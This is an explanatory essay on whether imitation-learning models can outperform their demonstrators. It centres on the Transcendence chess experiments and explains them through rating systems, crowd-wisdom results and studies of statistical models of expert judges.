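# Can a model that imitates recorded play become better than the players it learned from?

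## What does it mean for an imitator to exceed its demonstrators?

Imitation learning trains a computer program on a record of decisions that others made, such as the moves of chess players, the steering of drivers or the sentences of writers. The people or programs who made those decisions are called the demonstrators. Training rewards the program only for predicting what the demonstrators did, so it gets no credit for a brilliant move that nobody in the record played. This seems to imply that the program can at best match its demonstrators.

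Specialists also generally expect an imitator not to outperform its demonstrators. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that people are often confused about how a mimic could outperform its expert, and answer that imitation learning does not generally aim for this. They list other benefits: the imitator works when no human is available, runs faster than a slow algorithmic expert, and can handle larger problems than that expert could. They allow exceptions, mostly methods that add a mechanism to correct for poor demonstrations. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) start from the same expectation but report chess models with higher ratings than any player in their training data. They use "transcendence" to describe a model scoring higher than its best single demonstrator. How surprising their result is depends on what "better"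 means and on what the recorded games contain.

### From a recorded game to a move

In the simplest case, the model takes a chess position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move. A rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation is called a policy. Before training, the probabilities are more or less arbitrary. The training program takes a position from a recorded game, looks up the player's move, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this move becomes slightly more probable and the others slightly less. It repeats this for a very large number of positions. Training a model simply to predict the next action in this way is called behavioural cloning. Zhang and colleagues used about a billion games from Lichess, a free online chess server. Their models receive the moves so far as a string of characters and predict the characters that come next,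 without being given a picture of the board or the rules.

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss. For a single recorded move, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that move. The loss is 0.69 for a move given a probability of 50% and 3.0 for a move given 5%, so it rises steeply as the probability falls.

Suppose a position occurs 100 times in the record, and 60 players castled while 40 took a pawn. A model that gives castling 60% and the pawn capture 40% has an average loss of 0.67. A model that gives castling 90% does worse, at 0.98, and one that gives castling 100% has an infinite loss, because it gave zero probability to a move that 40 players made. The model that matches the players' shares exactly has the lowest loss. A well-trained imitator will therefore take the pawn 40% of the time, even if that move loses the game.

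Zhang and colleagues put this in general form. With unlimited data, and with every one of $k$ demonstrators equally likely to supply the move in any position, the best predictor is the plain average of their policies:

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the position, $y$ the move, and $f_i$ the policy of demonstrator $i$. A model that plays an average of these policies unchanged cannot score higher than the best of them, so the pessimistic expectation is right in this case.

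A setting called the temperature usually controls how the program picks a move from its probabilities. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At temperature 1, it picks each move with its learned probability. Lower temperatures favor the likelier moves. In the example, castling rises from 60% to 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 98% at 0.1. Near zero, the program almost always plays the likeliest move. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. Changing the temperature requires no further training.

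At a temperature near zero, the imitator in the example never grabs the pawn, although 40 of its 100 demonstrators did. This is an improvement only because the majority was right. If 60 had grabbed the pawn, the imitator would make that blunder every time. Lowering the temperature cannot remove a shared error, which is a mistake that most demonstrators make in the same situation.

Imitators can also fall short of their demonstrators. A small mistake can take the model to a position that no demonstrator reached, where it is more likely to make another. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis name these compounding errors as one of the main weaknesses of behavioural cloning. Chess gives them many opportunities to occur because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, after about move 15 a game will almost certainly have reached a position that most of the demonstrators never faced. The model then has to apply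 what it learned from similar positions.

Much of the strength of famous game-playing programs comes from two techniques other than imitation. Search means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing a move. Self-play means learning from games that a program plays against itself. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, explains that self-play falls outside the puzzle because the program observes directly whether it has won, and so learns from the result rather than from human behaviour. It is therefore unsurprising that programs trained this way have surpassed people in backgammon, chess and Go.

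Wars and political contests leave long records, but nobody has a simulator accurate enough for a program to fight them against itself a million times and learn from the results. In those fields, the record may be most of what a model can learn from, so it matters whether the model can become better than the people it imitates.

### What a rating measures

In chess, "better" usually means "has a higher rating". A rating is a number estimated from game results, and its purpose is to predict further results. In the Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised, a player A with rating $R_A$ who meets a player B with rating $R_B$ has an expected score of

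$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. For a lead of 200 points the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is 0.316, and one divided by 1.316 is 0.76. The stronger player should therefore collect about 76% of the points. The conversion table in the rating regulations of the World Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), gives the same .76 for leads between 198 and 206 points.

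An expected score counts each draw as half a win, so it can be higher than the share of games won. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, worked from 7.7 million tournament games. When White is rated 2500 and Black 2300, his figures give White 69.3% wins, 17.3% draws and 13.4% losses. That is 78% of the points, slightly above the formula's 76%, which leaves out the advantage of moving first.

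The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 300 points to every player in a federation would not change its predictions. FIDE describes the scale as arbitrary. A rating therefore has meaning only within the pool of players whose games produced it. FIDE uses Elo, while Lichess uses a later system, Glicko-2, which starts every newcomer at 1500. According to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*, even two servers with identical formulas would produce ratings that do not match, because different people play on them. Ratings can show that a model has exceeded its demonstrators only if they come from the same pool. For example, a model's Lichess rating of 1500 would not show that it had exceeded demonstrators whose limit was 1300 on FIDE's list.

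Even within a single pool, the formula is an approximation. Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, compared it with about 2.1 million games between people rated at least 2000 and found that players facing much stronger opponents did better than it predicts. But among engines (chess-playing programs) rated above 2900, he found that the weaker side did worse than predicted. Researchers often rate an imitator by playing it against engines and then compare its rating with human ratings, so a wide gap estimated this way may not translate exactly into results against people.

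Ratings also have sampling error. Glicko-2 gives each player a rating deviation, and Zhang and colleagues use twice that deviation on either side of the rating as a 95% confidence interval. A model rated 50 points above its best demonstrator, with a rating deviation of 50, could easily be no stronger.

### Better than whom?

A group of people offers several things to be better than. Cunningham sets out four standards for a model that answers questions, each of which compares the model's average squared error with a different human yardstick. Write $a$ for the true answer to a question, $\hat a_i$ for the answer of person $i$ out of $m$ people, and $E$ for the average over questions. The model's error then has to be no larger than:

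- the error of the average person, $\frac{1}{m}\sum_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$, which he calls the weak standard;
- the error of the averaged answer, $E[(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \hat a_i)^2]$, the medium standard;
- the error of the best person, $\min_i E[(a-\hat a_i)^2]$, the strong standard;
- the error left when the best person is chosen afresh for each question, $E[\min_i (a-\hat a_i)^2]$, the super-strong standard.

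The invented answers below show how far apart these can be. Three people and four models each answer two numerical questions, whose true answers are 10 and 20.

| Who answers | Question 1 (truth 10) | Question 2 (truth 20) | Mean squared error | Standards passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 11 | 23 | 5 | |
| Ben | 17 | 19 | 25 | |
| Cal | 11 | 27 | 25 | |
| Average of the three people's errors | | | 18.3 | |
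| Averaged answer | 13 | 23 | 9 | |
| Best answer to each question | 11 | 19 | 1 | |
| Model A | 14 | 22 | 10 | weak |
| Model B | 13 | 22 | 6.5 | weak, medium |
| Model C | 12 | 21 | 2.5 | weak, medium, strong |
| Model D | 10 | 21 | 0.5 | all four |

Model A is better than the average person, but averaging the three people's answers gives better results. Model B beats those averaged answers but still loses to Ann. Model C beats Ann, but a manager who knew to ask Ann about question 1 and Ben about question 2 would do at least as well without it. Only Model D does better than every way of choosing which person to ask about each question.

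In this table, a model that passes a stronger standard also passes the weaker ones, as the names suggest, but this need not be true elsewhere. Cunningham notes that the medium and strong standards can't be ranked in general, because the averaged answer may be better or worse than the best person's. Even passing the super-strong standard, the strictest, doesn't guarantee passing the medium one. Suppose two people answer 8 and 12 when the truth is 10. A model that answers 9 is closer than either of them, so it passes the super-strong standard, but it fails the medium one because the average of 8 and 12 is exactly right. When people's errors point in opposite directions, they cancel, which makes the average hard to beat.

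In chess, a knight move and a bishop move can't be averaged, so the nearest thing to an averaged answer is a vote, in which the crowd plays the move most of its members would play. Game results replace squared errors. Transcendence corresponds to the strong standard. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, it requires $R(\hat f)>\max_i R(f_i)$, where $R$ is the average reward over some set of test positions, $\hat f$ is the trained model and the $f_i$ are the demonstrators.

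A rating can provide evidence that a model meets the strong standard, but almost none that it meets the super-strong one. A model may have a higher rating than every demonstrator and still miss a move in some endgame that a few of the weakest players in the record would have found. Testing for the super-strong standard requires checking positions one at a time with a stronger judge, in practice an engine. Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily reach the first three standards, but that the super-strong one requires more than cancelling noise and pooling expertise.

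All four standards assume that someone knows the true answer. On many tests of language and image recognition, the "true" answer is a human label, and Cunningham observes that these tests would not show if a model had overtaken people. Chess is a convenient place to look for imitators that exceed their demonstrators because the rules, not human judgment, determine who won.

### What the record holds

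Two models can both be described as "trained on recorded games" even if their training data contained very different information. A record of moves alone shows which moves players chose in each position, but doesn't label those moves as good or bad. Training on it can only capture how often players of a certain kind make a certain move in a certain sort of position.

Adding the results of games gives a weak signal of quality, because a single result covers the whole game, including the winner's mistakes and the loser's good moves. A designer can still use it, for example by giving more weight to the winners' moves. The training strings of Zhang and colleagues contain results, but each result comes after the moves, so the model has no access to it while predicting them. The training also did not use ratings or any reward for winning. For most purposes, their experiment therefore counts as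 training on moves alone.

Engine annotations contain much more information, because a strong program attaches a judgement to each position, such as an estimate of the chance of winning or a value for every legal move. Distillation is training one model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower system. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish it from imitation with the example of a car at a crossroads. An imitator learns only that the driver turned right, while a distilled student also learns how the teacher divided its confidence between right and left, say 80% to 20%. Using engine annotations also changes the demonstrator. If a model learns from an engine's evaluations of positions from amateur games and then beats the amateurs, it has not exceeded its demonstrator, because it learned from the engine, not from them.

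Text about play, such as books, commentary, forum arguments and annotated games, is the loosest kind of record. It mixes moves and results with reasons and verdicts, and much of it was written after the game, when the writer already knew how it had ended. A commentator can explain a combination he would never have found at the board, so the judgement in the text may be better than his own play, or much worse if he has misunderstood the game. When a club player describes a grandmaster's game, a model that learns from the description has, in a sense, two demonstrators of very different strength, and it is unclear whose skill the model would have to exceed.

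## Why can a copy of many imperfect players beat each of them?

Zhang and colleagues worked out mathematically when a program that learns to imitate players from their moves alone can beat every one of them. In their theory, the improvement comes entirely from how the program picks its moves after training.

The theory starts from the averaged policy $\bar f$ described earlier, which a model learns from unlimited data when each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied any given move. It also assumes that the model can fit any pattern in the data, every demonstrator has a policy for every position and faces the same mix of positions, and every test position appears in the training data. Zhang and colleagues call these assumptions simplifications, and real chess records violate most of them.

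### Sampling from the average

Suppose that playing the best move in a position earns a reward of 1 and any other move earns 0. A policy's expected reward is the reward of each move multiplied by its probability, summed over all moves. This makes expected reward linear in the policy, which means that averaging several policies simply averages their rewards:

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i)$$

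A model that samples from the averaged policy never beats the best demonstrator (Proposition 1 of the theory), because an average cannot be larger than the largest number in it. If one player finds the best move in 70% of the test positions and another in 50%, the model finds it in 60%, as if a coin toss decided which player made each move.

The proof scores each position separately, but over a whole game, plain sampling can slightly outscore the best demonstrator if the demonstrators are good at different stages. Suppose a player must find two correct moves in a row to win, with two options each time. One demonstrator always gets the first move right and guesses the second, and the other does the reverse. Each wins half of the games. The averaged policy is right 75% of the time on each move, so it wins 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of games.

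### Choosing the likeliest move

Lowering the temperature can help much more. Suppose the averaged policy gives the best move in some position a probability of 0.5 and each of five blunders 0.1. Sampling finds the best move half the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability, which gives 0.25 for the best move and 0.01 for each blunder, and then rescales them to add up to one. The best move now has a probability of

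$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+5\times 0.01}=0.83$$

At a sampling temperature near zero, the program plays the best move every time. The blunders together are as probable as the best move, but that probability is split among five moves, each much less likely than the best one. Denoising means gaining skill by dropping errors that vary between demonstrators or from one occasion to the next.

Proposition 2 gives the general condition. Let $\hat f_{\max}$ be the policy that always plays the model's most likely move. If its expected reward is higher than the best demonstrator's, then so is the model's at every temperature below some threshold, and the converse also holds. The first direction follows because, as the temperature falls, the model's policy approaches $\hat f_{\max}$ and its expected reward approaches that of $\hat f_{\max}$. If this limit is higher than the best demonstrator's expected reward,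 the model's must be higher too once the temperature is low enough.

Zhang and colleagues define temperature slightly differently from most programs. They make each move's weight proportional to $e^{q/\tau}$, where $q$ is the move's learned probability and $\tau$ is the temperature, while most programs use $q^{1/\tau}$. In the example above, their formula would give the best move a probability of 31% at a temperature of 0.5, instead of 83%, and it does not reproduce the learned probabilities even at a temperature of 1. But as the temperature approaches zero, both formulas give all the probability to the most likely move, so Proposition 2 holds for either.

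Denoising doesn't require many players, because one player's moves on many occasions can serve the same purpose as many players' votes. Proposition 3 covers a single demonstrator who picks a legal move at random with probability $\rho$ and otherwise plays the best move. With 30 legal moves and $\rho$ = 0.6, this player chooses the best move 42% of the time (40% deliberately and 2% by luck) and each of the others 2% of the time. An imitator that always plays the most likely move would therefore play perfectly.

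The same result holds for any $\rho$ below 1, which shows how heavily it depends on the assumptions. At $\rho = 0.99$, the best move has a probability of 4.3% and every other move 3.3%. With unlimited data, the imitator is still perfect, but in practice it would need thousands of recordings of that one position to detect such a small lead reliably. The result also assumes that players blunder at random, but real players usually blunder by choosing a move that looks good, and it may look good to other players too.

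In Proposition 4, each of $k$ demonstrators is a specialist who plays perfectly in one type of position and at random in all others. With one specialist for each of ten equally common types and 30 legal moves per position, each specialist finds the best move 13% of the time. A model that samples from their average also finds it 13% of the time. But in every position the best move has a probability of 13% and each alternative 3%, so a model that picks the likeliest move always plays the best one. This again depends on errors being random. If three of the nine non-specialists shared a habit of playing the same bad move in some position, that move would be likelier than the best one, unless the model had learned to give the specialist more weight there.

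Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote, but the winning move needs only more probability than any other move, not more than half, and each demonstrator can split their vote among several moves. They illustrate this with two players who usually make different mistakes. For example, the first might play the best move 40% of the time and blunder A 60%, while the second plays the best move 40% of the time and blunder B 60%. Each player's most frequent move is a blunder, so a vote that counted only those moves would never select the best one. Averaging the players' probabilities gives the best move 40% and each blunder 30%, so the imitator plays the best move every time.

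### When errors are shared

Suppose that 55% of players fall into a trap, 30% find the right move, and 5% make each of three other mistakes. Sharpening the probabilities here makes play worse. The table shows how often the imitator finds the right move in this position, in the earlier position with scattered blunders, and in an even mix of the two.

| Temperature | Scattered blunders | Shared trap | Even mix |
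|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 23% | 53% |
| 0.33 | 96% | 14% | 55% |
| Near zero | 100% | 0% | 50% |

In the mix, the best of these temperatures is 0.33, not zero. At that temperature, the imitator gets most of the possible gain from positions with scattered blunders and still sometimes avoids the trap.

If every move is either right or wrong, an imitator at a temperature near zero finds the right move in exactly those positions where it is the most popular. The imitator beats all its demonstrators only if the share of such positions is higher than the best demonstrator's success rate. Suppose 20% of positions are traps, where the most popular move is wrong. In the rest, the demonstrators' blunders are scattered over different moves, so the right move is still the most popular. The imitator then finds the right move 80% of the time. If the average demonstrator finds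 it 46% of the time, the imitator is much better than average but still worse than a demonstrator who finds it 85% of the time.

The most popular move can also be wrong even when most players chose well. If two moves are equally good and 30% of players choose each, but the other 40% choose the same blunder, the blunder is the most popular move. The frequency of a mistake also doesn't indicate how serious it is, and in games such as poker, always making the same choice is a weakness.

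The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that a group can be right more often than its members, a result now known as the jury theorem. Suppose jurors choose between two options, and each is right with the same probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 60%, a majority of 3 jurors is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. As the jury grows, the figure approaches 100%. If each juror is right only 40% of the time, the figure approaches zero instead, so a large jury does much worse than a single juror.

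The hardest condition to meet is that the players' mistakes be independent. Suppose players choose between two moves and are right 60% of the time overall. If they are right 60% of the time in every position, a large enough vote is almost always right. But if they are right 80% of the time in half of the positions and 40% in the other half, the vote gets only half of the positions right, which is worse than an average player. The players are equally skilled in both cases, but in the second their mistakes fall more often in the same positions.

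According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier research on Go programs also found that diverse teams could outperform uniform teams whose members were individually stronger. A program that votes with copies of itself gains little if the copies make the same mistakes.

The best-known demonstration of the wisdom of crowds used numerical guesses rather than votes. In 1906, the English scientist Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight from a competition at a fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, an error of less than 1%. The median resembles the result of a vote because, if people always voted for the figure closer to their own guess, no other figure could win a majority against it.

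For averages, the gain can be calculated exactly. If $m$ people give answers $\hat a_i$ to a question whose true answer is $a$, and $\bar a$ is the average of their answers, then

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}(a-\hat a_i)^2=(a-\bar a)^2+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}(\hat a_i-\bar a)^2$$

The left side is the average person's squared error. The right side is the squared error of the averaged answer plus a measure of how much people disagree. Cunningham lists this as the first of five ways an imitator can beat people. It applies both to disagreement between people and to one person's inconsistency. In the earlier example of Ann, Ben and Cal, the average squared error of 18.3 consists of 9.3 from disagreement, which averaging removes, and 9 from the error of the averaged answer. The 9 remains because the averaged answer was 3 too high on both questions, and adding more people with the same bias would not reduce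 it.

The forum post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* applies Galton's result to language models and attributes the fair-goers' errors entirely to random noise, reasoning that they knew about oxen. One commenter objected that this shows only that a model might reason better than people, since bias rather than noise could explain most human errors. Galton's result can't settle this, because people at a livestock fair had seen many oxen and could learn what they weighed, whereas people judging an unfamiliar question may all start from the same wrong idea.

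### Models of expert judges

Psychologists found a real case of the single noisy demonstrator decades before anyone trained a chess network. They were studying experts who combine several pieces of information into a judgment, such as a diagnosis. Dawes, in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), recalls that Paul Meehl's 1954 review had already favored statistical formulas over clinical intuition. Those formulas took their weights from actual outcomes, which gave them an advantage over a pure imitator. More surprisingly, psychologists also found that a formula could beat an expert even if it had learned only from that expert's judgments.

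In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested this on 861 psychiatric patients who had been clearly diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Each had completed the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that gives scores on 11 scales. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate how psychotic each patient appeared from these scores alone. Goldberg fitted a linear regression to each psychologist's ratings, finding the 11 weights that best reproduced them without using the diagnoses. He then measured how closely the psychologists' ratings and the models' predictions each correlated with the diagnoses, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

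| Source of the judgments | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Linear formula fitted to the diagnoses | .46 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | .43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | .39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | .35 |
| Model of that average | .33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | .31 |
| Typical psychologist | .28 |

Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. Goldberg had fitted and tested these models on the same patients, but when he fitted them on one tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. The typical improvement was small, at about .03.

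Goldberg attributes the improvement to consistency. A clinician who is tired, bored or distracted may judge the same profile differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. But a formula also discards any insight that it can't express as a weighted sum. The difference between the model's accuracy and the expert's is

$$\Delta = G R_e(1-R_s)-C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

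Here $R_e$ is how well a linear formula can predict the truth, and $R_s$ is how well a linear formula can predict the expert's judgments. $G$ is how closely those two formulas agree, and $C$ is how closely the expert's departures from their own formula track the truth. For the typical psychologist, Goldberg's figures give a gain of about .07 from consistency and a loss of about .05 from discarded insight. For the average of all 29 psychologists, the loss is still .05, but the gain is only .04 because averaging has already removed most of the inconsistency, so modeling the average made it slightly worse.

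The averaged judgment beat the typical psychologist but not the best one, so averaging did not produce transcendence here. The most accurate model, a model of the third-ranked psychologist, did beat every psychologist. But nobody could have picked it out without knowing the diagnoses, and Goldberg found no reliable way to identify the best judge from the judgments alone.

He also quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser (1965) that if several judges share a misconception about what a piece of information is worth, a model of their judgments will contain it too. If a psychologist always gives too much weight to one scale, the error is consistent, so the regression will reproduce it.

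Other studies have mostly found the same advantage for models. In an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson (1961), described by Goldberg, one participant learned to judge shapes from their size, form and color, and the participant's judgments had a correlation of .84 with the right answers. A linear model of those judgments reached .89, even though the experimenters deliberately chose a nonlinear rule. Dawes studied a graduate admissions committee that judged 111 applicants on four pieces of information. According to figures compiled in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), the correlation with later faculty ratings was .06 higher for a model of the committee's decisions than for the decisions themselves.

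The broadest evidence comes from *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which combines results from 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 tasks.) On average, people's judgments had a correlation of .55 with the truth, compared with an estimated .64 for models of those judgments. The models' advantage was greatest when the outcome was predictable but the judges were inconsistent, and smaller when judges had more expertise.

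The gap of .09 may overstate the models' advantage. Many of the papers did not report $C$, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero in those cases, which effectively assumes that the experts had no insight beyond a linear formula. They considered this reasonable because of how experimenters had constructed the tasks, more than three quarters of which came from laboratories. They also note that only tests on new cases can properly establish how accurate such models are.

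Kaufmann and Wittmann, who left out studies in which judges received feedback, also found that models were more accurate on average, but their list includes clear exceptions. When clinicians estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests, models of their judgments did worse than the clinicians by .14 to .17. In another study, models of insurance managers' predictions about which salesmen would succeed did worse than the managers by .08. In such cases, the parts of people's judgment that the model left out apparently contributed more to accuracy than the consistency it added.

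These regressions needed no temperature setting because they predict a single number for each case. That number is a kind of average, so most of the expert's day-to-day fluctuations are gone from it. A chess imitator predicts a probability for each move. Because moves cannot be averaged into one move, the fluctuations remain in its policy until a lower temperature removes them.

### Voting on positions that occur only once

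The voting explanation is weaker when few recorded games share a position. By Condorcet's figures, if 60% of players would choose the better of two moves, the more common choice in 11 recorded games is the better one only 75% of the time. With one recorded game, the most common choice is just that player's move. Most middle-game positions occur only once. Zhang and colleagues found this for most positions between about move 16 and the endgame, so they could measure how much players disagreed only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves.

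A program that stored every position separately would learn only one move for a position that appeared once in the records. If that move was a blunder, changing the temperature could not correct it. The program would also have no basis for choosing a move in a new position. To combine the players' choices like votes, the model has to treat many different positions as the same problem.

Limited room pushes neural networks to apply what they learn from one position to similar ones. The chess models of Zhang and colleagues have 50 million adjustable numbers and were trained on 12.5 billion characters (100,000 steps of 125,000 characters each). A network of that size can't store all of these games, so it has to use the same numbers for many positions. Each recorded move therefore changes the model's probabilities in other positions that it represents in a similar way.

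For example, suppose a dataset contains 1,000 different positions, each recorded once, in which a knight attacks the player's king and rook at once and the player can capture the knight. In 700 of them the player captures it, and in the other 300 the player misses the capture and makes some other move. If the network represents all these positions as "the attacking knight can be taken", it will learn to give the capture a probability of about 70%. At a low temperature, it will take the knight almost every time, including in positions where the only recorded player missed it.

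Goldberg's regressions pooled cases in the same way. Few if any patients would have had identical sets of 11 scores, but each regression used only 11 weights to fit a psychologist's ratings of all 861 patients. Misjudging one patient therefore had little effect on the weights, and similar misjudgments in the opposite direction could cancel that effect.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which almost no question appeared twice. Each input consisted of 100 random numbers, and a fixed linear rule assigned it to one of ten classes. Five simulated experts each used a slightly corrupted copy of the rule. A randomly chosen expert labeled each of 10,000 training examples, and a linear model learned from those labels. At low temperatures, the model beat the best expert when the experts' rules differed enough from one another. Pooling can therefore work without repeated questions,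 but in this simulation the model had the same form as the true rule and the experts' errors were independent by design, neither of which is guaranteed in chess.

For chess, the evidence about pooling is indirect. Zhang and colleagues plotted the numbers that their network computes in its last hidden layer, just before its prediction, on a two-dimensional map that places positions with similar numbers close together. They colored each point by the chance of winning according to Stockfish, a strong open-source chess engine. Positions in which one side was clearly winning tended to lie near each other, although training had not included any evaluations. The network evidently groups positions by more than the exact sequence of moves. But the map doesn't show whether the network groups together positions that call for the same move, as a useful vote requires.

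Poor grouping can create mistakes that the demonstrators didn't make. Suppose a distant bishop defends the knight in 50 of the 1,000 positions, so capturing the knight loses the queen. Even if all 50 players noticed the bishop, a network that doesn't separate these positions from the other 950 will still capture the knight.

Training encourages the network to make such distinctions only if they help to predict what people do. If the players overlook the bishop and capture the knight just as often when it is defended, knowing about the bishop does not help to predict the capture. It does help to predict the opponent's reply, so the network may well learn to recognize that the knight is defended. But it will still give the losing capture a high probability, because it learned to predict players who ignored the bishop.

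## Do chess models trained on weak players' games outplay those players?

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory with three chess models, ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500, each named after the highest player rating in its training data. These caps are low for Lichess, where the mean rating is 1525 and only 5% of people are below 1000, according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020). ChessFormer 1000 therefore learned from some of the weakest players on the site, and ChessFormer 1500 from roughly the lower half.

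At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, so they outplayed every player they had learned from. ChessFormer 1500 was about as strong as the best players in its data.

### How ChessFormer plays

The training games were played from January to October 2023. Training one model took 6 to 12 hours on a single processor. A trained model can write an illegal move or nonsense, and it loses the game if it fails to produce a legal move in five attempts.

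The opponents were levels 1, 3 and 5 of Lichess's weakened Stockfish, with a tenth of a second per move. Each model played 100 games against each level. Zhang and colleagues had earlier estimated their ratings at 1552, 1842 and 2142. By the Elo formula, a model rated 1500 should score about 43 points out of 100 against level 1, 12 against level 3 and 2 against level 5, so most of the information about its strength comes from the games against level 1.

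"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" gives ChessFormer 1000's rating as around 1500 in one place and about 1450 in another. Even the lower figure implies that it would score about 93% against a player rated 1000. ChessFormer 1300, which is rated about 200 points above its cap, would score about 76% against a player rated 1300.

Zhang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5, and the models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. This is the strongest evidence for their theory, but two features of the set-up make the experiment an imperfect test.

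The models write single characters, so the temperature applies to each character rather than to the whole move. Chess notation starts with a letter for the piece, so at a low temperature the players in effect vote on the piece first and then on the square. Suppose a model gives the bishop move Bb5 a probability of 45%, the knight move Nf3 30% and the knight move Nc3 25%. Bb5 is the most likely move, but the two knight moves together give the letter N 55%, so at a temperature near zero the model writes N and then f3.

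The rule about illegal moves may also explain part of the rise in rating at low temperatures. At a high temperature the model is more likely to write improbable characters, some of which produce illegal moves. Lowering the temperature may therefore help partly by reducing forfeits, rather than by averaging out players' blunders. The five attempts limit forfeits at high temperatures but hardly help at 0.001, because the model writes almost the same thing each time.

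### A few positions account for most of the gain

A second measurement avoids the problem with forfeits. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 played at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish level 1. They drew 100 moves from the model at a temperature of 1 in each of the roughly 3,800 positions where it had to move. They then used full-strength Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move, and repeated the comparison for a temperature of 0.75.

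| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top three | Among its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, with a margin of error of 0.17. In many positions, the choice among plausible moves made little difference, but in some, the chance of winning rose by more than 5 points. In one example, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and Black loses heavily unless the rook moves to one particular square. The model often misses this move at a temperature of 1, but plays it more consistently as the temperature falls.

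The average gain of 2.15 points could explain a lead of several hundred rating points because it applies to each move, and the model made about 38 moves per game. The gains don't simply add up, since further mistakes matter less once a player has lost the queen. Even so, avoiding one or two blunders that large can often change the result of a game between weak players.

ChessFormer 1000 is still a weak player by Stockfish's standards. At the lowest temperature, 70% of its moves differ from Stockfish's first choice, and a third are outside Stockfish's top five. Its average winning chance of 40% also fits a rating somewhat below level 1's.

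### Why did ChessFormer 1500 stop at its cap?

Zhang and colleagues think that stronger players' games contain too little diversity for a model trained on them to outplay those players. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. On this view, removing the noise improves weak play much more than average play.

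To check this, they measured how much players disagreed in the same position. If a share $p_y$ of players chose move $y$ and there were $n$ legal moves, the normalized entropy is

$$H=\frac{-\sum_y p_y\log_2 p_y}{\log_2 n}$$

The entropy is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. The researchers sampled a million games from each dataset and used the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 2,700 to 3,200 per dataset. As they had predicted, the average entropy was highest in the data capped at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500.

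This is weaker support than it seems, because entropy measures all disagreement, including the harmless kind. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves. If players split evenly between two equally good moves, the entropy is 0.20, and lowering the temperature gains nothing. If 80% play the right move and 20% blunder, the entropy is only 0.15, but lowering the temperature removes every blunder. Entropy would also tend to fall with rating simply because stronger players find the best move more often. The common positions come from openings and endgames, while many of the blunders that decide games happen in the middlegame.

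Another possible explanation is that none of the three models could have played much better than 1500, whatever its training data. Their rating caps spanned 500 points, yet they finished at about the same strength. This would be expected if they were limited by network size, training time or the difficulty of playing from text without seeing a board.

The models may not have been trained for long enough. Training programs usually make large adjustments to a network at first and progressively smaller ones later, so that it can settle. The settings that Zhang and colleagues list would shrink the adjustments over 400,000 steps, but training stopped after 100,000, when by their formula each adjustment was still at about 87% of its maximum scale. Each model was also trained on only 12.5 billion characters, which at roughly 400 characters per game is about 3% of the billion games in the collection.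 Longer training might have raised all three ratings, and perhaps lifted ChessFormer 1500 above its cap.

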